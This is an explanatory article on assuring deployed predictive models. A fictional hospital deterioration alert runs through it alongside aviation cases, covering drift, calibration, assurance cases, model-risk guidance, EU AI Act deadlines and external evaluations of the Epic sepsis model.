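# Assuring a deployed predictive model: drift controls, sufficient explanations, bias testing and readiness to roll back

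## The model, the process it serves and the ways it can fail

A predictive model turns recorded data into a score, forecast or category that a person or a fixed procedure uses to make a decision. Unlike a chatbot, it doesn't write text or take actions itself. Hospitals have used such models for decades. In *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) estimated from a national survey that 71% of non-federal acute care hospitals in the US had predictive models built into their electronic health records in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. The most common use was to predict inpatients' health trajectories or risks.

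Some of these models serve a safety-relevant business process, meaning routine work in which a wrong or missing model output can contribute to physical harm. Such a model needs checks before anyone relies on it. The checks need to continue for as long as it runs, because the data it receives and the people it describes change.

### Three models and what depends on them

On a hospital ward, the process the model serves is watching for patients who are getting worse. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* describes a model that uses vital signs, laboratory values, demographics and nursing documentation to estimate the chance that a patient will die or move to intensive care within 24 hours. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) reports that up to 5% of hospital patients deteriorate in this way, and patients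 die more often when staff are slow to escalate their care.

Aircraft maintenance has a slower version of the same problem. Planners control corrosion by sending inspectors to each aircraft at fixed intervals. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) outlined an alternative in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning. A model would use each aircraft's flight locations, exposure to temperature and rainfall, de-icing agents and cargo to predict corrosion at particular places in its airframe. Planners could then bring an inspection forward or postpone it. A forecast that is too low would let corrosion spread. Meissner (2025) reports in *Regulatory Pathways to Certifiable CBM Solutions in Aviation* that airlines still limit this kind of maintenance to non-critical tasks.

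The third case is industrial inspection, which EASA works through in the same paper. An inspector warms a composite panel and photographs it in infrared, where trapped water or separated layers appear as warmer or cooler patches. A model marks the suspicious areas and classifies the damage by type and severity. The inspector then decides whether the panel is sound, has damage within the permitted limits, or needs closer inspection or repair. Many such inspections aim to find damage before it grows to a critical size, so a defect that both the model and the inspector miss can lead to structural failure.

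Assurance means giving justified confidence, through evidence others can check, that a model is acceptable for a stated use. *Systems and software engineering* (2025), the final draft of an ISO/IEC/IEEE international vocabulary standard, similarly defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". The standard defines a claim as a true-or-false statement with stated limits, conditions and duration, so "the model is good" does not qualify. For the infrared inspection, EASA expects the user to show that the trained model correctly classifies a full set of reference samples with known artificial defects. For the ward, the comparable evidence comes from checking alerts against what then happened to the patients. For the corrosion planner, it comes from what inspectors find in places the model rated as low risk.

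The draft standard expressly excludes services that an organisation operates on an ongoing basis, which leaves a gap because a deployed model is part of such a service. *AssuranceOps*, from the Norwegian certification company DNV, addresses that gap. It argues that an engineering team can release, monitor and restart a model smoothly and still have no argument that the model is suitable for its job. Engineers write down that argument as an assurance case, which they have to update with each new release and each change in the model's surroundings.

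### A hospital alert in numbers

The following hospital is fictional, and its round numbers serve to make the arithmetic easy. A model scores 200 ward patients once a day. Of these, 10 will deteriorate within 24 hours, which means death on the ward or transfer to intensive care, the outcome that studies of such scores commonly use. Nurses receive an alert for every patient whose score reaches a set level. An average day looks like this:

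| | Deteriorates within 24 hours | Does not deteriorate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 8 correct alerts | 19 false alerts | 27 |
| No alert | 2 missed patients | 171 correctly left alone | 173 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

Sensitivity is the share of real events that the model flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-events that it leaves unflagged, here 171 of 190, or 90%. Precision is the share of alerts that turn out to be real events, here 8 of 27, or about 30%. A nurse who answers an alert will therefore find a patient who is about to deteriorate just under a third of the time, although the sensitivity and specificity seem high. Non-events outnumber events by 19 to 1, so wrongly flagging 10% of them produces 19 false alerts, more than the 8 correct ones.

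The model replaces an older scoring rule, which had a sensitivity of 70% at the same specificity. The rule would find 7 of the 10 patients and raise the same 19 false alerts, so the model finds one more patient each day.

Real rules of this type add up points for abnormal vital signs. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* describes the best known of them in England, NEWS2, which takes no account of age, frailty or laboratory results and produces many false positives. It would be a mistake to assume that a newer model beats such a rule. Edelson and colleagues compared six scores on 362,926 hospital stays at seven hospital campuses of the Yale New Haven system. The machine-learning model eCARTv5 came out best. The original NEWS, which a nurse can work out on paper, did better than the other two AI scores in the comparison, one of them the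 widely available Epic Deterioration Index. (Edelson is also affiliated with AgileMD, the company that markets eCART, which is a reason to want the ranking repeated by others. It does not obviously touch the finding about NEWS.)

The example's invented precision of 30% is generous. In the same study, the six scores had a precision of between 6% and 17% at the moderate-risk settings. Most of the difference arises because deterioration was rarer. The published figures imply that only about 1 in 90 of the Yale observations came within 24 hours before a deterioration, against 1 in 20 in the fictional hospital. If that hospital had 2 deteriorating patients a day instead of 10, the model's precision would fall to about 7.5%, even though its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. A supplier's precision figure from a hospital with sicker patients is therefore nearly useless for predicting the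 model's precision at one's own hospital.

Performance figures also depend on the unit counted. At its moderate-risk setting, NEWS had a sensitivity of 52% when Edelson and colleagues counted single observations, and 84% when they counted whole hospital stays and gave credit for an alert at any point before the event. Both figures are correct. The example counts one score per patient per day, so its figures can be compared only with others that use the same unit.

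### Thresholds, probabilities and late answers

The model gives each patient a probability, and an alert goes off when that probability reaches the threshold. Lowering the threshold finds more of the 10 patients but adds to the 19 false alerts, and raising it does the reverse. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) argue that the threshold should be chosen on medical grounds rather than to get the best statistical summary, because the usual summary treats a missed patient and a false alarm as equally bad. In their example, a model for ovarian tumours, surgeons who perform extensive surgery when the probability of cancer is 10% or higher accept up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. Clinicians from different countries put the acceptable threshold between 5% and 40%, so two hospitals can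 reasonably use the same model with different thresholds and miss different numbers of patients.

A threshold of 10% makes sense only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies. Among patients given a probability of 20%, for example, about one in five should deteriorate. A crude check is to add up the day's 200 probabilities and compare the total with the number of patients who deteriorate, which is about 10. If the total is near 10, the model is right on average. If it is 20, the model predicts twice as many events as occur.

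Calibration is separate from discrimination, which is the ability to give higher scores to patients who will deteriorate than to those who will not. Discrimination is usually measured by the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the event has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, though no patient would reach the threshold for treatment. They add that even good discrimination and good calibration do not show that a model improves decisions, since neither accounts for the consequences of errors.

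All of these measures need the label, the true outcome to compare with the prediction. The label delay is the time between a prediction and the moment its label is known. On the ward, it is at least 24 hours for a patient who stays well. For corrosion, it lasts until someone next opens up that part of the aircraft, and a low forecast may postpone that inspection.

### How the data change

Drift is a change after deployment in the inputs, in the outcomes or in the relation between them. X is everything the model receives about a patient, and Y is the outcome. P(X) is the mix of patients as the data describe them, P(Y) is how common deterioration is, and P(Y|X) is the chance of deterioration for a patient with given data. The definitions that follow are standard, and *dashi* (2026), a paper on a software library for studying such changes, gives them with clinical examples.

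Covariate shift changes the distribution of the inputs, P(X), but leaves P(Y|X) as it was. Suppose the hospital opens a heart surgery ward. The model now receives data from more patients with a certain pattern of blood tests, but a patient with any given pattern runs the same risk as before. Whether the shift does damage depends largely on how much the model learned about such patients in training.

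Label shift is a change in how common the outcome is, P(Y), while deteriorating patients look the same as before. A bad influenza season could double the number of deteriorating patients from 10 to 20 a day. If sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the model would give 16 correct alerts and 18 false ones, and would miss 4 patients. Precision would rise from 30% to 47% even though the model missed twice as many patients, so a hospital that monitored only precision would conclude that things were improving. The model's probabilities would also be too low.

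Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), the relation between the inputs and the outcome. For example, a new treatment may stop patients with certain symptoms from getting worse. Their inputs look the same, so the model still gives them high scores, and more of its alerts are false.

These are idealised cases. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) notes that P(X) and P(Y|X) can change together, and that a remedy designed for only one of these changes will then fall short. Drift is harmful only when it worsens the model's performance by more than a tolerance set in advance, and much drift stays within that tolerance.

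A data fault is a change in how people or computers record or process the facts, while the facts themselves stay the same. In the model's inputs, it can look exactly like drift. Faust, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice*, describe a case at the Mayo Clinic, where they monitored a model that predicts which inpatients need palliative care. The clinic had adopted a new laboratory code for troponin, a blood test for heart damage. The model did not recognise the code, so the test appeared to be getting rarer. The team fixed the problem by linking the new code to the old input. Retraining on the faulty data would have fitted the model to a decline in testing that had not happened.

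Labels can have the same problem. The sepsis model from the software company Epic performed worse in an outside evaluation than in the company's own, and *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* reports that part of the drop came from a more careful definition of sepsis in the outside data. The code around a model can also contain faults that raise no error message. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements do not measurably improve 30-day ICU mortality prediction* lists several such faults found during the study. One of them, a difference between training and use in how the software filled in missing values, shifted the AUROC by 0.13 on its own.

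The line between a data fault and drift is not sharp. If nurses begin to measure blood pressure every two hours instead of every four, the recorded data change even though the patients have not. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) shows that such a change in what staff record, and when, can alter both the observed inputs and their apparent relation to the outcome. The definition above counts this as a data fault, although nobody has made a mistake. Telling faults from real change requires a deliberate test after an alarm.

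### Five ways to fail

The model may never have worked at the hospital using it. In the Yale data, the Epic Deterioration Index had an AUROC of 0.86 at one campus and 0.73 at another in the same health system. A hospital that buys a model based on its published average performance could get results like those at either campus.

The model may also work less well for some people. If 2 of the day's 10 deteriorating patients belong to a minority group and the model misses only those 2, its sensitivity is 80% overall, but 100% for the majority and zero for the minority. A developer interviewed for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* described a model that did very well on one group and failed on others.

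Users can also misread a model that works. EASA warns in its concept paper that an inspector who trusts the software may look less carefully at a panel it has passed. On the ward, the opposite error is at least as likely. Of the 27 daily alerts, 19 are false, and Edelson and colleagues expect staff to ignore a tool with a high rate of false alarms. EASA lists both over-trust and under-trust in a paper for a 2026 conference of civil aviation directors.

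A model that works well at first can get worse without anyone noticing. *Trustworthy AI series, part three*, an article by the Smith Institute, a consultancy, calls it "silent degradation" when users stay confident while reliability falls. If the alert's sensitivity fell from 80% to 70%, the wards would miss three patients a day instead of two, and the hospital would lose the whole advantage over its old rule. Nurses would not see the change from the bedside. According to Chang and colleagues, only 58% of US hospitals with predictive models in 2024 evaluated or monitored all or most of them after introduction.

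Finally, the hospital may be unable to withdraw the model safely. The Mayo team had a red warning stage, at which staff were to stop using the tool until it was repaired. How well this works depends on what staff can use instead. If the fictional hospital can return to its old scoring rule within the hour, it will miss about one more patient a day than with the model. If it switched the rule off when the model arrived, and new nurses have never learned to use it, all 10 patients depend on somebody happening to notice.

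## Setting out what must be shown before the model is used

Before anyone tests the ward alert, the hospital has to write down what the tests must show. If it waits for the results, it can find a reason to accept almost any figure. Staff first state the alert's intended use and its limits, then trace how a wrong output could reach a patient. Next, they write claims with measurable thresholds. Finally, they give each claim its evidence, an owner, a monitor and an action to take if the claim fails.

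### From intended use to claims

The fictional hospital intends to use the model once a day to estimate the chance that an adult on a general ward will die or move to intensive care within 24 hours. A nurse examines every patient whose score reaches the threshold. The hospital excludes children, maternity patients and people receiving end-of-life care. It also forbids staff from checking a patient less often because no alert has appeared, since nobody has tested whether the model can safely be used to reduce checks.

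The statement should also describe the model's surroundings. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of models that predict deaths among Covid-19 patients in intensive care, which are highly sensitive to each hospital's admission criteria. Those criteria vary with demand and capacity. The ward alert has a similar weakness, because transfer to intensive care is part of the outcome it predicts. When the unit is full, a patient who should move there stays on the ward, and a correct alert may be recorded as false.

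Next, staff work out how each kind of wrong output could affect patients. If a score is too low, no alert appears, the nurse next sees the patient on the routine round, and the doctor arrives hours late. If there are too many false alerts, nurses leave other patients to answer them and begin to put off answering. A patient can also come to harm without any wrong score. If the data feed fails overnight, the screen shows no alert for a patient the model never scored, and the nurse assumes the patient is at low risk.

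At each link, staff ask what else could stop the error. Hawkins and colleagues accept a less strict requirement on the model where another part of the system provides a backup. They want the analysis to include people as well, and to account for automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output. On the ward, the backup is the routine round. If the round catches one of the day's two missed patients in time, one patient a day still gets late care. If managers later halve the number of rounds because the model is in use, the analysis is out of date even though the model has not changed.

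Each danger then becomes a requirement in ordinary words, such as "staff reach a deteriorating patient in time to help", and only afterwards a figure. Hawkins and colleagues point out that reading a 40 mph speed sign as 30 does less harm than reading it as 70, though each counts as one error. Overall accuracy would mislead the hospital, because a model that never raised an alert would be right about 190 of the 200 patients, or 95%, while the real model is right about 179, or 89.5%.

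Thresholds can come from the performance of an existing system, from published standards, or from the judgement of experts and users. The hospital can compare the model's sensitivity of 80% with the 70% achieved by its old scoring rule. It sets the minimum in the claim at 75%, because a minimum of 70% would trigger action only once the model had lost its advantage. At 74% the model would still find more patients than the rule did, so the hospital should not switch back as soon as sensitivity falls below 75%. The claim needs one level that starts an investigation and a lower one that ends the model's use. Since whatever weakened the model may also have weakened the rule, the hospital keeps calculating the results of both for the same patients.

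The complete set might look like this, with thresholds as fictional as the hospital:

| Claim | Evidence before use | Owner | Monitor in use | Action on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The model flags at least 75% of patients who deteriorate within 24 hours | Test on local records, then a silent trial | Lead ward doctor | Monthly sensitivity of model and old rule | Below 75%, investigate; if no better than the old rule, return to the rule |
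| 2. The wards receive at most 30 alerts a day, averaged over a week | Silent trial | Chief nurse | Daily count | Find the cause before touching the threshold |
| 3. No listed patient group has a sensitivity more than 10 points below the overall figure | Local test by group | Patient safety lead | Quarterly sensitivity by group | Add nurse rounds for that group while investigating |
| 4. By 8 a.m., 98% of patients have a score from current data, and the screen marks the others "no score" | Test with the data feed switched off | Data engineer | Automatic daily check | Nurses apply the old rule to unscored patients |
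| 5. Nurses recognise at least 8 in 10 wrong alerts planted in an exercise | Exercise with ward nurses | Head of nurse training | Exercise every six months | Change the display or the training, then repeat |
| 6. Every ward can return to the old rule within an hour | Unannounced drills, including a night shift | Ward operations manager | Drill every three months | Before release, delay it; afterwards, run the rule alongside the model |

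The owner should be one named person with the authority to carry out the action in the last column. The actions also need thought in advance, as claim 2 illustrates. In the influenza season described earlier, the model raises 34 alerts a day, exceeding the limit of 30, even though the model works exactly as before. An owner who hurriedly raised the threshold to reduce the count would miss more patients in the worst weeks of the year.

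### The argument that joins evidence to claims

An assurance case supplies the reasoning missing from the table, namely why these six claims are enough and why the evidence supports them. Hawkins and colleagues use a common definition of a safety case, which is an assurance case about safety: a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. The top claim here is that the alert is acceptably safe for adults on this hospital's general wards. The six narrower claims support it, and the evidence supports those six.

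Claim 1 is that the model, once in use, will flag at least 75% of patients who deteriorate. The evidence might be a silent trial in which it flagged 240 of 300 such patients. The argument is that the trial covered the same wards, the same kinds of patient and the same data feed as the live service. If the hospital then opens a heart surgery ward, the trial result is still true, but the argument no longer covers all the patients. Many engineers draw claims, arguments and evidence as separate shapes in a diagram, using Goal Structuring Notation, so that a reviewer can see which claims lack support.

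AMLAS, which Hawkins and colleagues developed at the University of York, is a method for building this case alongside the model. It mainly addresses models that learn from labelled examples before release, which describes most predictive models. The work has six stages:

1. Scoping: engineers decide which of the system's safety requirements fall on the model, given its surroundings and the people who use it.
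2. Safety requirements: they translate these into measurable performance and robustness, meaning performance on inputs that differ somewhat from the training data.
3. Data management: they specify how relevant, complete, accurate and balanced the data must be. Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind kidney model whose training data came overwhelmingly from men (93.6%), although it was meant for both sexes.
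4. Model learning: developers build the model and test it internally.
5. Verification: people working independently of the developers test it on data kept out of development.
6. Deployment: engineers connect the model to the wider system, test it in realistic scenarios, and arrange to monitor whether the assumptions still hold.

Each stage produces part of the written argument, and a failure at any stage can send the team back as far as the requirements. The method takes a lot of work. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies it to a pedestrian detector for emergency braking and counts 34 pieces of safety evidence from the process. If a hospital buys its model, many of the corresponding documents will belong to the supplier.

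AMLAS leaves two gaps that matter on the ward. It explicitly assumes that the system's safety requirements are right, so following it would not reveal that the hospital had left the failed data feed out of them. It also covers the period after release only in outline. Hawkins and colleagues note that a complete case needs argument and evidence that the model's observed behaviour continues to meet the requirements, but they refer readers elsewhere for the details.

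UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, first published in 2020, offers a way to handle the second gap. Its safety performance indicators are live measurements, each with a threshold and tied to a particular claim in the safety case. When a measurement crosses its threshold, the claim is in doubt and someone has to fix the system or the argument, even if nobody has been harmed. An ordinary dashboard figure, such as 27 alerts yesterday, doesn't require anyone to act. It becomes an indicator when the hospital ties it to the claim that nurses can cope with up to 30. The fourth column of the table applies this idea. It works best for claims 2 and 4, which can be checked the same day. Claim 1 depends on outcomes that are known only later, and a month's figure can fall below 75% by chance.

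*Operational AI Deployment Assurance* (Alsayed, 2026) goes further and proposes using such measurements to determine the model's status. It combines four quantities into a single score: the disagreement between fairness measures, the sensitivity of that disagreement to the choice of threshold, and the gaps between groups in false alarms and in missed cases. Depending on the score, the model is deployable, restricted, due for reassessment, under escalated review or blocked. Linking results to decisions is sensible, and the last column of the table does this more simply.

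The evidence for this scheme is slight. Alsayed tested it on one dataset of faces, with one baseline model and two attempts to repair it. Alsayed discusses health care but did not test the scheme there, and there was no live trial. The weights in the score were chosen by judgement. One repair lowered accuracy from 78% to 75%, left the gap in false alarms unchanged and slightly widened the gap in missed cases, yet the score rose from 0.48 to 0.52 and the model moved to a milder status. The three printed scores do not follow from the printed formula, because no set of non-negative weights adding up to 1 produces them all. A hospital could borrow the status names but has no good reason to rely on the score.

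### Paperwork and independent challenge

A hospital could fill in the whole table and still learn nothing from it. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the aircraft for the Ministry of Defence, but Charles Haddon-Cave's Nimrod Review (2009) found that it had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. Those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and the safety case became paperwork that documented this belief. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued more generally in 2011 that people whose task is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and tend to overlook other evidence. She would have them look for ways it could be unsafe.

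Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases. The review recommended making them shorter, giving the people who operate the equipment a real part in them, and calling them "risk cases" to change the writers' frame of mind. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby later proposed Assurance 2.0, in which writers record "defeaters", the reasons why a claim might be false, and show how they dealt with each one. For example, a full intensive care unit is a defeater for the trial result behind claim 1. Bloomfield and Rushby largely accept Leveson's point and build it into their method. Both sides argue mainly from accidents and from how people tend to reason, so it is uncertain how much harm a better-written case prevents.

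Authors can also list weak defeaters and dismiss them, so it helps to have a critic who did not write the case and has the power to stop the release. US banking regulators call this "effective challenge", and the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* names three conditions for it. The critics need enough expertise to judge the model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to bring about changes. The last is the easiest to neglect. A junior analyst at the hospital may notice that the silent trial left out night shifts but be unable to delay a launch that the chief executive has announced.

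### How much effort a model deserves

That guidance, SR 26-2, also helps decide how much checking a model needs. The Federal Reserve's covering letter of 17 April, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), replaces the 2011 guidance SR 11-7 and describes the new text as most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. The agencies judge a model's materiality by its purpose and by its exposure, meaning how much the bank's decisions depend on the model's output. A model that is immaterial on both counts may need little more than to be listed in the inventory and monitored for changes that would make it material. A material model needs more rigorous oversight.

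In the fictional hospital, a model that forecasts how many meals to cook could cover the same 200 patients as the alert, but its purpose is far less serious. The agencies consider the model's inherent risk separately, including its complexity, its assumptions and the quality of its inputs. They also advise assessing models together. If the alert and a bed-planning model use the same laboratory feed, one fault in that feed can affect both.

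When a bank buys a model, the agencies still expect it to understand the model's design and development data, validate the model, and compare its output with real outcomes, even if the supplier withholds its code, data or method. The hospital can do much of this without the supplier's cooperation, because none of the six claims requires access to the code.

Validation generally comes before first use, but the guidance allows exceptions, such as for an urgent business need. The bank then pays closer attention to the model's limitations, explains them to the relevant people, and adds controls such as restricted use or closer monitoring. During an epidemic, the hospital might likewise start the alert on two wards and leave the routine rounds unchanged. It should still require claim 6 to be shown before the first day, since it is most likely to have to withdraw a model that hasn't been tested.

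The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and a bank that departs from it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone, although supervisors may still act on unsafe practices or breaches of law. A supplier's claim that its product "complies with SR 26-2" therefore means little. The guidance covers traditional statistical models and other AI, but excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". It would cover a model like the ward alert, but not a tool that writes summaries of patients' notes. The accompanying bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, *Model Risk Management* (2026), announces a coming request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

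A more serious problem for a hospital is that the agencies define model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences. A missed patient may cost the hospital very little money, so a literal reading could rank the ward alert below a billing model. A safety-relevant process has to start from the hazard analysis instead, which covers how badly an error could hurt someone, how many people it could affect, and how likely somebody is to catch it in time. The definition of a model also needs adjusting because it leaves out simple arithmetic and rule-based procedures with no statistical theory behind them, which could exclude a points score like the hospital's old rule. That rule belongs in the inventory because it is the fallback.

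### What EU law requires, and from when

Unlike the banking guidance, the EU's AI Act is binding. Its strictest general duties apply to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it serves a use the Act lists, such as recruitment or education. It can also be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that falls under certain EU product laws and needs assessment by an outside body. Those laws cover medical devices, so a ward alert that counts as a medical device and needs outside assessment would be high-risk.

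The European Commission's *Article 15* requires a system to achieve "an appropriate level" of accuracy and perform consistently throughout its life. The provider, normally the company that supplies the system, must declare in the instructions the accuracy level and the measures used. The Act gives no figure, so the 75% in claim 1 has to come from the hospital's own reasoning. The article also mentions backup or fail-safe plans as one way to make a system robust.

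The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the system to be supplied in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand its limits, interpret and override its output, stop it in a safe state, and stay aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* describes responsibility for this bias as divided asymmetrically between providers and deployers, the organisations that use the systems. The hospital would be unwise to treat a warning in the supplier's manual as a solution. The exercise in claim 5 tests whether the hospital's own nurses can resist a wrong alert.

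Monitoring falls to both parties. Under the European Commission's *Article 72*, the provider must collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's lifetime, according to a written plan. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for that plan. The deployer's duties, in the European Commission's *Article 26*, include:

- giving oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
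- making sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative;
- monitoring the system according to its instructions, and keeping the logs under its control for at least six months;
- informing the provider and the authorities, and suspending use, if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health or safety.

To meet this last duty safely, the hospital needs the tested fallback in claim 6.

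These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for systems on the Act's list and in August 2027 for those in products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems on the list and on 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products, which would include the ward alert. The Commission must also specify by August 2027 where product law already gives equal protection, and may then limit the overlapping AI Act duties.

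A system already on the market before the date these duties start to apply to it is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The official text gives this date in its paragraph on systems already on the market, so a public hospital buying a new type of alert in 2029 should not count on the extra time, although the law firm Cooley presents 2030 as a deadline for public-sector systems in general.

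The Act applies differently in other industries. The 2026 regulation moved machinery out of the group to which most high-risk duties apply directly, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028. In aviation, the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it makes rules for AI safety components. An airline using a model to plan corrosion inspections would therefore find its duties mainly in aviation law.

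## Testing accuracy on local data and in a silent trial

Even if a supplier has tested the ward alert elsewhere and reported a sensitivity of 80%, the fictional hospital still has to measure sensitivity on its own wards. It does so first on past records, and then in a silent trial, in which the model scores current patients but the staff treating them cannot see its outputs.

### Why a supplier's figures may not hold

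A model can look better than it is when most of the test patients are easy to classify. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a model at Mass General Brigham, a health system in the northeastern US. The model predicts sepsis, an extreme response to infection that damages the organs. The model's AUROC was 0.89 across 198,494 hospital visits, but in 68% of those visits the patient went home from the emergency department. Among patients admitted from that department, the AUROC was 0.75. A hospital that wants a model for admitted patients needs the figure for that group, because a supplier may well advertise the higher overall one.

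Hospitals also record data differently. Nurses at one may enter vital signs at the bedside, while nurses at another enter them at the end of a shift. The same model, run at 8 a.m., would then have fresh readings at the first hospital and old or missing ones at the second.

Some inputs reflect what staff already suspect. The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model used antibiotics as an input, but a doctor who orders them is usually already worried about infection, so an alert after the order comes too late to help. Dutta and colleagues cite an earlier study in which that model's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when researchers counted only scores from before treatment began.

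### The Epic Sepsis Model from 2021 to 2026

Epic released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on their own hospital's records, covering 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. The model had scored each patient every 15 minutes. The researchers identified sepsis in 2,552 stays, or 7%, using surveillance criteria as well as diagnostic codes backed by clinical signs.

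The AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of all stays and still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one case. Doctors had often acted already, and only 183 of the sepsis patients the model flagged, or 7% of all those with sepsis, had not received antibiotics in time.

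The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives Singh's explanation of the gap. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened. A model tested this way gets credit for finding cases that clinicians have already found. Singh said Epic's definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients, but did not call the company's analysis wrong.

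Other hospitals' results for the first version varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests. Researchers at Northwell Health pooled the published evaluations and got 0.65, according to TechTarget, so Michigan's result was fairly typical.

In 2022, Epic released a second version, which each hospital can tune on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. To make the sites comparable, they chose the threshold at each one that found 60% of the sepsis cases:

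| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Threshold needed | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site, but its thresholds do not transfer between sites. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have found fewer than 60% of its cases. The 60% figure excludes patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, when the model gives no reliable score. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, a sensitivity of 60% there falls to about 42%.

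Staff at all four systems could see the alerts during the study. An alert could prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the study's definition of sepsis relied partly on those orders, so the alerts may have made the model look more accurate. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the launch, which suggests that any such effect was small.

Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding the scores. They also tested the same scores against three accepted definitions of sepsis and obtained AUROCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. This range is almost as wide as the range across the four health systems, so comparing two suppliers' figures is of little use unless both used the same definition. At a threshold that balanced missed cases against false alarms, the model found 82% of cases but still flagged 21% of all visits, and 11% of the flagged patients had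 sepsis.

Wong and colleagues report that more than 100 health care organisations still used the old version in August 2025, compared with 95 using the new one.

### Testing on past records

The test data should come from a later period than the training data, because the model will be used on patients who arrive after its training. Dutta and colleagues trained their model on visits from January to May 2023 and tested it on visits from March to August 2024. A test on a random split of one period is easier to pass, since both halves share the same equipment, habits and sometimes even patients. The fictional hospital asks its supplier when the training data end and tests the model on data from 100 later days.

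Staff then look for leakage, which is information in the test data that the model would not have in real use. Diagnostic codes are a common source. Hospitals finalise them only after discharge, yet *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* describes models that use them to predict what happens during the same stay. For example, a code for brain death predicts death in hospital very well but does not help a nurse. Staff need to check when someone entered each value as well as the time recorded for it, since nurses may backdate vital signs. Pandey (2026), in the practitioner opinion piece *Your ML model passed every test*, suggests also asking the developer how many test records nearly duplicate training records and whether anyone calculated averages or scaling factors from the full data before splitting it.

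An antibiotic order is a different problem, because the model would also have it in live use. Recalculating the results using only scores from before staff acted corrects for this. Suppose that in 300 of the ward's 1,000 deteriorations, a nurse had called the intensive care team before the daily score, and the model flagged 290 of these. It flagged 510 of the other 700, so its sensitivity for patients whom the alert could help is 73%. That is below 75%, even though the overall figure of 80% passes claim 1.

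The choice of cut-off action also matters. In the Mass General Brigham data, removing scores after the first order for antibiotics or blood cultures did not lower the AUROC under the definition used for training. Removing scores after the first order for a lactate blood test, which doctors often request when they suspect sepsis, lowered it from 0.89 to 0.75. Dutta and colleagues conclude that performance did not fall significantly before clinicians recognised sepsis, which is hard to reconcile with the lactate result.

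Errors at the top and bottom of the risk range can cancel out in the daily total. Staff therefore also check calibration by sorting the 20,000 scores into ten groups, from lowest to highest risk, and comparing each group's average prediction with the share of its patients who deteriorated. An error that looks small can be large relative to the risk of a rare event. Dutta and colleagues measured an average gap of about 5 percentage points between predicted and observed risk in a population where only 2.9% of visits involved sepsis. They warn that a score of 60 from this model does not mean a 60% risk.

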